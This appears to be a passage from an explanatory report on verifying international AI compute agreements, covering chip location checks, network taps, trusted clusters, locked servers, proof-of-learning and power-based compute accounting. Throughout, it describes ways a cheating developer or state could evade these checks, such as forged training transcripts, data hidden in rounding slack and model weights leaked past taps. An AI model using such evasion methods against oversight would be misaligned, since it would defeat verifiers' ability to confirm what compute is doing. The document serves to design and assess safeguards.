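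Inspectors can take randomly chosen chips apart one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the published layout. The chip industry already uses these methods to investigate failures and settle disputes over copied designs. The work is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a Verifier with many microscopes and sample chips could examine different layers at the same time. It could also examine only the security component.

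Harack and colleagues are more sceptical because nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical. A clean sample therefore can't guarantee that the chips still in use are clean.

How much this matters depends on how many altered chips the cheating requires. Suppose the Prover has 10,000 chips, a tenth of them altered, and inspectors scan 50 at random. If scanning always reveals an alteration, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. If the Prover needs only one altered chip, the chance of finding it is 50 in 10,000, or half a per cent. Sampling is therefore a good defence against large-scale secret work, but a poor one against a single chip that gets inside a cluster's protected area and copies what the others are processing. If the chips come from a foreign supplier, the victim of that copying might be the Prover.

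Many of the experts in the RAND interviews favoured **dedicated security modules**, parts of the chip that handle only security. Leading AI chips lacked them, and Nvidia's used a processor with broader duties. A small module is easier to design carefully and cheaper to scan. Keeping the software small helps for similar reasons. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and people found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep other software separated on a shared machine, have only tens of thousands of lines. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that a program of that size meets its specification, though such proofs take a lot of work.

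The expert's remark that researchers kept breaking security modules still applies. Baker and colleagues conclude that, without a major effort, on-chip methods will probably contain unfixable flaws that a Prover can exploit, though they don't rule out that existing chips are secure enough. Scher and Thiergart also warn that current chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state, which is the most important opponent here.

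### Location checks and US law in late 2026

The United States has been moving towards a much simpler kind of reporting, in which a chip helps to show where it is. The aim is to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China.

The method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs the answer with its private key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Answers to several servers narrow the area. A smuggler can delay an answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed one up. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security problem, since a smuggler who extracted it could have another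 device answer from the permitted country.

Under a treaty, location checks would help rule out hidden clusters by showing that known chips had stayed where the Prover said they were, but they would not show what the chips were computing. Armed forces also may not want a rival to know exactly where their computers are, although a less precise check would reduce that problem.

Nvidia began with optional software for verifying where its chips are. According to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, the company had demonstrated the software privately but not yet released it, and the software used the chips' Confidential Computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and presented it mainly as a way for owners to monitor their equipment, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify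 Where its AI Chips are Running*.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the owner's servers collects data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

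On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that, according to Nvidia, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. That would be 2.5 per cent of the 4 million that Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. The company also promised to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it disclosed no penalties for refusing. Nvidia also did not give a start date or explain how it would check locations during audits. The figure of 100,000 therefore shows that the software can run widely, but it is weak evidence of whether the software would detect smuggling.

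Fleet Intelligence would need large changes before rivals could use it to check each other. It sends its data to Nvidia, and a Chinese Verifier would have no more reason to trust Nvidia's servers than its chips. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

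In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. Its original text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using techniques "feasible and appropriate" at the time, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that their products had reached forbidden users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

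That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports his account. Nvidia has not confirmed it, and Foster says the company never put the statement in writing. The dispute may be narrower than it seems, because the bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies. Signals from the chip are the hardest of these options to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they are also the cheapest.

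Supporters hope to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act. Accounts of its progress differ. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already contained it, while Infobae reported that the Senate was still considering whether to include it. Congress had not settled the matter by 3 December. On that date, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing at up to 65 per cent.

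The Chip Security Act would let the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require anyone operating an advanced processor to have a licence, and the processor would have to verify that licence before connecting. Foreign buyers would then risk a remote shutdown, unless the law also gave them some say over the licences.

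## Off-chip verification by reading the traffic between chips

Off-chip methods use a separate device to monitor AI chips. This device only has to copy, measure or compare, so engineers can choose its parts for security rather than speed and attach it to chips that are already in use. If the device has a flaw, the owner can replace it without replacing the AI chips.

Hardware security is still difficult off-chip. Attackers have broken dedicated security devices too, and Baker and colleagues claim only that suppliers, commercial incentives and complexity cause fewer problems off-chip than inside an AI chip.

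One of the two off-chip layers works by reading network traffic. Frontier models are spread over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Prompts and commands also enter the data centre, and answers leave it. A *network tap* copies this traffic as it passes. To hide a forbidden job, a developer would have to keep the job's data off the tapped cables or disguise it as data from a permitted job.

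### How both sides come to trust a device

A dishonest Verifier could use a tap to spy on the Prover, because model weights and customers' messages pass through it. It could also disrupt a data centre by sending one command to thousands of taps. The Verifier, in turn, worries that the Prover will alter the tap so that it records only traffic that complies with the agreement.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, perhaps one they develop together. Publishing the design should also help people find its flaws. One of their interviewees described a hardware security laboratory that does 90 per cent of its test attacks on open-source systems, because these are easier to study and their makers are more willing to change them.

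The Prover also needs to know that the installed taps match the design. It can oversee their manufacture, scan them, and take a random sample apart. The Verifier can seal them in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect some of those later, with the Prover's staff accompanying the inspectors throughout, as happens in nuclear arms control. The Prover can also keep the taps off the internet and let out only an agreed amount of data, which makes it harder for the taps to leak secrets and for the Verifier to send them all a command.

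In the working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026), Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever trust the same chip. Researchers have built a sabotaged chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

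Alternatively, each side can use its own chips and watch the other's. Cankaya and colleagues do this with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in one fibre between two. A splitter contains no electronics, so it is much easier to inspect than a chip.

The Verifier's tap can turn each piece of traffic into a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The tap sends only hashes to the Verifier, and a splitter on that fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything sent. The Prover has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and check whether the tap has sent anything else. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or form of the light signal. To prevent this, the Prover runs the signal through its own relay, which sends the hashes on at times the tap cannot control. The Verifier uses another splitter, after the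 relay, to check that the hashes are unchanged.

### Trusted clusters

The Verifier can't determine from a hash whether the work was allowed. That requires a computer to examine the original data, and neither side will want the other to control that computer alone. A trusted cluster divides control between them. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, so the Prover can't rig the results. The Prover supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the cluster.

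People the Prover trusts would run an outer room around the cluster. They would block unauthorised cables and radio signals, possibly with a large metal cage. They would also check what the screens show and make sure operators don't leave with storage devices. Someone could bribe a guard, but the Prover already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

Very little information should leave the cluster. At a thousand one-bit answers a day, copying out a terabyte of model weights would take more than 20 million years, but Cankaya warns in a draft that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. A deliberately triggered fault can reveal one bit, so the parties would also need to agree on how many faults to tolerate. If the Prover knows which tests will run, it can predict some of the output and look for anything extra. The cluster handles only samples, so it might need as few as three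 server racks, which would be easier to guard this strictly than a whole data centre.

To repeat the Prover's work, the Verifier may want the cluster to use the same model of chip as the Prover, but that chip could contain the hidden flaws that off-chip verification is supposed to avoid. The Prover could instead convert its code to run on other chips. Software could also emulate the original chip, but one RAND interviewee estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which rules out emulation for all but tiny samples.

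Cankaya's draft suggests giving the untrusted chip the inputs of a calculation but withholding the Prover's claimed answer. A rigged chip can't copy an answer it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation to pass. A small device that the Verifier trusts then compares the chip's answer with the Prover's.

### From a sample of traffic to a verdict

Baker and colleagues outline a protocol for using the taps. First, a tap records a random sample of the data entering and leaving the chips, including their instructions. Trusted hardware then reruns the sampled instructions on the sampled inputs and checks that the outputs match the recorded ones. Finally, the Verifier compares the traffic with the declared program to confirm that the cluster ran only that program.

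The Verifier must compare the traffic with what the declared model would produce. Suppose the developer in the running example declares its old, harmless model but serves customers with the dangerous one. Re-running the sampled instructions reveals nothing wrong, because the dangerous model's arithmetic is correct. The Verifier discovers the lie only by finding that the declared model could not have produced this traffic.

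In 2025 this last step was unsolved, and Baker and colleagues listed it among the main research problems for the layer. A sample consists of fragments from a job spread over many chips, and the Verifier has to link them to a program that the Prover wrote, possibly to mislead.

Rounding makes it harder to compare a re-run with the original. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A re-run may differ slightly from the original even if no one cheated. If the Verifier tolerates small differences, a cheater can hide information in them.

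*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern software for running finished models gives repeatable results, and that a Verifier can reproduce them bit for bit if it knows certain factors. According to Cankaya's draft, the only one of these factors that changes while a model is running is the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. The Prover could log it as a single number. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also published fully repeatable code for its V4 model, supposedly with little loss of speed, which suggests that the method can work outside a laboratory.

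One critic of the draft objected that repeating a computation exactly requires every component to behave predictably, and that any software update could break this. The critic later withdrew the objection for running finished models but not for training, where each step depends on the steps before it. Cankaya also treats training as a separate problem and would start with finished models.

Reproducing an answer exactly can show that the declared model produced it, but not that the same chips did no other work. To rule out other work, the Verifier needs taps that would catch it, or separate evidence of how busy the chips were.

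False alarms also remain a problem, because a mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The same critic pointed out that a Prover could keep its cheating within the normal range of errors until inspectors got used to dismissing them. Cankaya's draft proposes tests to learn what typical false alarms look like, followed by agreed stages of disclosure and investigation, but it leaves the procedure largely undefined.

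### Where to put the taps

A tap captures the most when placed next to a single AI chip, where it can record everything the chip exchanges with its neighbours. But these links carry terabytes of data a second. They are also proprietary, and manufacturers may package the link hardware together with the chip, so adding a tap would require redesigning that hardware. Taps between servers are easier to fit and handle around 100 gigabytes a second, but they miss traffic that stays inside a server. Baker and colleagues think such taps may be more useful as a supplement to re-running declared work than as an independent check.

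Neither kind of tap could store all the traffic it reads. A tap beside a chip, reading 1 terabyte a second, would fill a 1-terabyte drive in one second. A tap between servers, reading 100 gigabytes a second, would fill the same drive in ten seconds, or 8,640 drives a day. If each tap kept only a random ten-thousandth of the traffic, one drive would last just under three hours beside a chip and about 28 hours between servers.

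Checking a small random sample can still reliably reveal false records. If one record in a thousand is false and the check always detects a false record, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This holds whether the data centre produces a million records or a billion.

The RAND paper concentrates on traffic between chips, but a Verifier could also put taps elsewhere. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, Cankaya compares several tap positions. The costs below are paper estimates of the equipment's price relative to the data centre's.

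| Position of the tap | What the Verifier can check | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Prompts, answers and commands | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Which data and models the chips load, and which models they save | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Samples of intermediate results | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links within a rack | Exchanges between neighbouring chips | Costly, with no firm figure |

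Copper links are a growing obstacle. A splitter can copy light but not an electrical signal, so tapping copper means modifying a switch or adding a device that receives and re-sends the signal. Either would require a manufacturer's cooperation and take at least a year to reach production. Nvidia already connects 72 AI chips by copper in one system and plans to connect 576. Some groups of Google's AI chips contain more than 9,000 chips. If the Verifier tapped only the links between such groups, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one group without any of its traffic crossing a tap.

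The number of taps needed is another difficulty. A Verifier who wanted small margins of error might need one for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Using one tap per server rack would reduce the work but leave more room for undeclared jobs.

### Taps at the edge of the data centre

The edge of the data centre is much easier to monitor because so little data crosses it. Cankaya estimates that 256 AI chips serving customers produce 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 250 bytes per token, including the packaging that an online service adds, that is 96 megabytes a second. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send out about 75 gigabytes a second, which is less than the RAND figure for a single tap between servers. Cankaya estimates that the tap hardware would cost $885,000 even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, compared with about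 $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a large data centre built by xAI.

Stock exchanges provide a precedent. Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because European rules require records that regulators can audit. Traders on such networks may want to hide what they do, but they lack a government's resources for breaking into the equipment.

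Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It would hash the contents of all traffic in both directions and send the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover kept the contents. The Verifier could later pick any hashes and require the Prover to put the matching data into a trusted cluster. If the Prover had altered the data, it would no longer match the hash. The device would also standardise the timing and labels of outgoing data so that the Prover couldn't hide messages in them.

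This method works well for the running example. A developer who releases the dangerous model to millions of people has to send them millions of answers, all of which cross the edge. When the Verifier samples these answers, it will find that the declared model doesn't reproduce them.

The edge tap limits how much data chips can send out but doesn't stop them from doing undeclared work, so it is less useful against a secret job with a small result. The largest remaining gap is in the answers, where a Prover could hide data in the small differences that an inexact re-run has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits a second this way, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the Prover controls all the answers. Exact re-runs could bring the figure close to zero,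 but until they are possible, an edge tap can't rule out that someone is smuggling out a whole model.

The gateway also has to be the only way for data to get out. Inspectors would have to make sure that the building had no secret cables or transmitters and that nobody was signalling through the power lines. If the traffic is encrypted, the Prover has to give the trusted cluster the keys, perhaps after each session ends.

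Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated the design, at about 39 megabits a second. Real equipment would have to be thousands of times faster. They point to network hardware that already handles such speeds, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

### Locked servers and Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Taps only work at sites the Verifier knows about. For hidden clusters, off-chip verification relies partly on locked server enclosures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) describes the best-developed proposal, the FlexHEG.

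In this design, all data to and from the enclosed AI chips must pass through a secure processor beside them, called the "guarantee processor". If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign its claims and, optionally, destroys the AI chips. The guarantee processor might require a software update every three months and block the chips if none arrived.

The processor issues signed receipts for the work it monitors, and devices can combine these receipts. Suppose three devices each certify how many calculations they contributed to a model. Another device can add up the figures and certify only that the total was below the legal limit, so the Verifier never learns the exact number.

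Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious. Each device would enforce internationally agreed rules automatically, without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit what rules could be added later, so that no government could use the devices for surveillance. Proposals from 2024 therefore emphasised servers that lock themselves.

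By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that important parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A device can't detect malicious intent from a chip's calculations, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check. People would also need enormous trust in a new technology to leave it uninspected, but inspectors need a list of owners and locations, which removes much of the promised privacy. States might also see automatic enforcement as violating their sovereignty. The 2025 version therefore treats enforcement as optional and gives equal attention to devices that only provide evidence.

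A guarantee processor used this way resembles a network tap because it reads what enters and leaves the chip. That is why Baker and colleagues list FlexHEGs under the network tap layer and locked servers as a separate mechanism for addressing hidden clusters. The lock still needs another method to decide whether work is allowed. It might also let an undeclared server do permitted work, unless the server needs a regularly renewed licence to run.

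Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of a FlexHEG is technically feasible. In a draft, Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to any processor that rivals would both have to trust, and doubts that anyone will soon make equipment fully tamper-proof against a powerful state. Cankaya has the stronger case at a declared data centre, because guards and cameras can protect the equipment and splitters can expose a dishonest device. None of these helps at a data centre the Verifier has not found. A FlexHEG would be most useful there, but also hardest to secure, because its enclosure would have to withstand a state that can work on it in private for as long as it likes.

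Work on hardware is at an early stage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers changes to new chips and additions to existing ones, including a way to reuse the component that connects a server to its network. A project called TamperSec is developing protection for AI hardware against physical tampering, and the engineering company Amodo Design is working on parts of Cankaya's system. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people attended a workshop to plan what to build, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. In an April 2026 research note, Cankaya still called for a working prototype of a secure tap, recommended starting with a small system that only runs finished models, and expected off-the-shelf parts to be enough.

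## Off-chip verification by re-running work and measuring power

Network taps work worst where AI chips sit closest together, because the links there carry too much data to copy cheaply. The other off-chip layer mostly doesn't need that traffic. In Baker and colleagues' version, the Verifier re-runs samples of the declared work, measures power use to look for undeclared work in known data centres, and tracks AI chips to rule out secret data centres. Compliance tests run on a trusted cluster, as they do with taps.

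Re-running work and measuring power depend on each other. A developer who secretly serves the dangerous model could pass a re-run by handing over genuine answers from the old, harmless one, but it would then have to run both models. If the models were similar in size, the chips would do about twice as much work as the developer declared, and power readings could reveal the difference.

### Repeating part of a run

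During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. The Verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random and loads the earlier one onto trusted chips, along with the declared code and data. It then repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the later checkpoint. For a finished model, the Verifier picks prompts at random, runs the declared model on them and compares the answers with the declared ones. Some other jobs that run on AI chips, such as physics simulations, also pass through intermediate states, so the Verifier can check them in much the same way as training. If the two sides can't agree on which chips to trust, Cankaya would have each side repeat the work on its own chips and compare the results.

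Re-running even a sample of the training takes a lot of computing. Suppose a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations has 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the trusted cluster has 200 chips that each do 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. Repeating one stretch of training between checkpoints takes about 87 hours, so the cluster can check about 25 stretches in 90 days. The Verifier then has a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch if a tenth of them are false, but only a 22 per cent chance if one in a hundred is.

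A match shows that the record is *faithful*, meaning that the declared program gives the declared result, but not that the developer ran that program. A developer could take a finished model, claim that its weights were the random starting point, and submit a record in which they barely change. Every stretch would reproduce well. The Verifier therefore also needs the record to be *unique*, meaning that doing the declared work is the only practical way to produce it.

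### From settling ownership to checking training data

The method began as a way to settle ownership disputes. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, asked how a developer could prove that it had trained a model that someone else also claimed. Their answer relies on the way training works. At each step, the computer uses a small batch of data to calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the model's errors. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces those errors:

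new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The real developer has a chain of checkpoints leading to the finished model, while a thief has only the last one. The thief could try to forge the chain by working backwards, but Jia and colleagues calculate that this takes at least as much work as training forwards. They also intended the method for developers who spread training over other people's computers and want to check that those people did the work. To save computation, the Verifier re-runs the training between only some pairs of checkpoints.

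A state that has trained a model on forbidden data is a harder opponent for a Verifier than a thief is. A thief has no reason to forge if forging costs as much as training, but the state might spend that much again to hide what it did.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to agreements between governments. In this design, firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, and inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the Prover has to supply a training transcript containing the data, settings and checkpoints. The two sides then check that this training would have put those weights on that chip. The snapshots tie the transcript to real machines, so a developer can't simply invent a harmless run. But that tie depends on the chip's own security features, so the design shares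 the weaknesses of the on-chip layer. Shavit presented it as a high-level plan that identified unsolved problems.

One of them was how to tell a true transcript from a forged one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter standard than Jia and colleagues, under which a verifier should almost always accept an honest transcript and reject a false one, even if the forger can use more computing power than the original run. By then other researchers had found ways to fool the 2021 scheme. Choi and colleagues didn't claim to have met their standard, and offered a set of practical tests instead.

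To make a transcript unique, the protocol prevents the developer from choosing the starting weights and the data order. The developer hashes every item of training data, combines the hashes with a number it chooses, and hashes the result to produce a seed that fixes the weights and the order. Changing one bit of one item produces a completely different order. A developer who trained on forbidden data therefore can't later substitute an innocent dataset, because the checkpoints would not fit the order that dataset requires.

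To check that a transcript is faithful, the Verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for its audits as all the developers put together. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on text it has never seen. They measure this for each item of data:

memorisation = average error on unseen data − error on this item

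In an honest training run, the model's memorisation of each stretch of data is highest at the checkpoint saved just after that stretch. The Verifier can measure memorisation by running the model on a few items from the data, without doing any training.

### What the experiments caught

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to a billion weights. They then forged transcripts and tested whether they could detect the forgeries.

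When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later model showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. They could smooth out the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but these failed the memorisation test even when it used only 1 per cent of the data. In another forgery, they claimed that the model had trained on more data than it had. With the same 1 per cent sample, the test distinguished honest stretches of training from those that had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

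For an AI agreement, the most important forgery is training on extra data and leaving it out of the transcript. The memorisation test missed this entirely, because the Verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved further than usual in the altered stretch, and re-running that stretch exposed the forgery. This worked when the researchers added 50 per cent more text of the same kind, and when they added only 5 per cent of a different kind, taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. They admit that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect small additions such as those that plant a backdoor.

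The new tests would take about 1.3 per cent of the computing used for the original training, if running a model takes a third as much computing as training it. This figure excludes the re-runs, which the Verifier still needs in order to catch hidden data. If the Verifier can't afford suitable hardware for the re-runs, Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover repeat the chosen stretch on its own cluster with checkpoints closer together. The Verifier could then pick one of the shorter stretches and have the Prover divide it in the same way, until the remaining piece is small enough to check.

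GPT-2 was already old and small in 2023, so the results are promising but weak evidence about frontier training. Memorisation was clearer in larger models, which helps, but it weakened towards the end of training. The method also can't handle reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the training data is produced during the run and nobody can fix its order beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer didn't generate this data in a way that would help it forge a record, but they have no tested way to do this.

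### When the program itself is dishonest

Choi and colleagues tested false data and false checkpoints, but a developer can also write deceptive training code. The code might load weights prepared in advance instead of learning them, and a re-run would match perfectly.

Baker and colleagues would make the developer split its code into standard parts, so that the weights can change only through a simple function of the gradients. The Verifier could then calculate some gradients with its own code and check them against the developer's. An AI model could also inspect the program for suspicious features. They list many such constraints, including limits on when the developer could have produced each result, but don't know which combination would rule out every forgery. Because the tests are rules of thumb rather than proofs, someone may find a new way around them.

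Power measurements would make forgery harder. If the Verifier knows that a data centre did almost no undeclared work, it also knows that the developer had little computing power to spare for building a false record. The problem is then closer to the one Jia and colleagues started with, where the forger has to use less computing power than an honest developer. But this argument is partly circular, because the Verifier needs accurate declarations before it can tell how much work was undeclared.

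Training also has to be repeatable enough to compare a re-run with the original. In the GPT-2 experiments, honest re-runs differed much less from one another than from the forgeries. Google DeepMind said it trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, so training can be repeated exactly on at least some hardware. Google's chips have long given repeatable results, whereas Nvidia's usually run faster when they can vary the order of their calculations.

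### Checking answers when the hardware varies

The Verifier can re-run finished models exactly if it controls the right factors, but a large company may use several kinds of chip and its own software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tolerates these differences. It cites an experiment in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, with deliberate randomness switched off.

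A language model produces an answer one token at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A seed determines the noise, so if the Prover and the Verifier use the same seed, any remaining disagreement between their tokens must come from rounding or from a change to the model or its settings.

The Verifier feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model and calculates a gap for each token:

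gap = highest total − total for the token in the answer

Suppose the Verifier's highest total is 7.31, for "river", but the answer contains "stream", which has a total of 7.30. The gap of 0.01 could easily be a rounding difference. If the token's total were 2.00, the gap of 5.31 would be much more suspicious. One token is weak evidence, so the Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range it gets from honest machines. The Verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating them one by one.

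More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly separate the original model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A compressed copy behaves much like the original, so a developer who substituted an entirely different model should be easier to catch.

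The test is less precise when the Verifier has to allow for several kinds of hardware. With Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips both allowed, it still detected every change the researchers tried on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, within a few thousand tokens. On a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness setting, because honest runs on the two chips differed by about as much.

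Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed records of the model's internal calculations, and needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. The serious limitation is that these records show only that the text and the calculations match, not that the model generated the text. Someone could write any answer, run it through the declared model and submit genuine records.

The researchers were mainly thinking of customers who want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for. A company that compresses a model to save money may not be trying to beat this test, but a state violating a treaty would be. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that developers could probably get around existing prototypes for checking answers because these leave too much slack. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that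 combines this test with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot goes beyond software experiments, but a rack is much smaller than a frontier data centre.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the slack. Such a proof shows mathematically that the Prover did a calculation correctly, and reveals nothing else about it. But these proofs are extremely slow to produce. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months. Cankaya's system overview keeps such proofs as a second choice in case they improve.

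Re-running answers also requires someone to keep the prompts, which may include medical records or classified documents. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. To protect privacy, they suggest deleting prompts after a few days if nothing looks wrong, letting large customers keep their own logs, and exempting small ones. A drawback of the exemption is that small customers might not notice if they were getting answers from a smaller model than the developer claimed.

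### Counting chip-hours

To find undeclared work, the Verifier subtracts the work it has confirmed from the total computing a data centre did, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Meters on each server's power supply units can show when its chips are active. A developer that reported a tenth of its machines as idle while they served the dangerous model would therefore have to explain why they were using so much power.

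It is much harder to work out how much computing an active chip did. Depending on the job and the software, a chip may run at less than 1 per cent of its peak speed or at around 90 per cent. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to deal with this.

| Method | Total computing | What the declared work explains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient use | Active chip-hours | The chip-hours the work would need at a high assumed efficiency | Estimating that efficiency |
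| Infer operations from power | Operations estimated from power readings | The declared operations, with an allowance for repeated calculations | Converting power into operations |
| Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | The chip-hours in which power use and other readings look as expected | Other work may produce the same pattern |

The method based on efficient use has a simple formula:

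chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. Suppose meters show that 10,000 chips were active for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the developer declares a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run accounts for 17.4 million chip-hours, or 80 per cent of the total. The developer has to explain the remaining 4.2 million with other declared work, such as failed experiments or serving customers. If the Verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation, the same run accounts for only 13.9 million chip-hours, or 64 per cent.

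If the developer is honest and ran its chips at 40 per cent, the higher assumption causes a false alarm. Even after the developer has explained everything else, about 3.5 million chip-hours appear to be missing. That is what 1,600 chips would provide if they ran secretly for the whole period.

The lower assumption could let the developer hide work. If the developer's engineers reached 50 per cent but the Verifier assumed 40, the run would have taken 13.9 million chip-hours, but the Verifier would attribute 17.4 million to it. The developer could use the difference for a secret training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter the size of the declared one.

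Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency, because this leaves less room for cheating. To limit false alarms, they would use the best efficiency a developer could achieve in practice, estimated from similar jobs or a theoretical model of the chips. The Verifier could also help an inefficient developer improve. This would mean giving technology to a rival, perhaps for payment, but the rival's gain would be limited because developers already commonly reach around 50 per cent efficiency in training.

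The estimate would have to be very accurate to catch smaller violations. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests accounting for more than 95 per cent of computation, by different technical means, so that developers couldn't secretly generate much data for reinforcement learning. In the illustration, a 5 per cent margin is about 1.1 million chip-hours. A Verifier who assumed 42.5 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 40 per cent would use up nearly all of that margin with that one error.

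### Reading power more closely

A Verifier could instead estimate how many operations the chips performed. The simplest method is to multiply the energy they used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But this efficiency varies with the job, the chip's clock speed and temperature, and how often it moves data to and from memory. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

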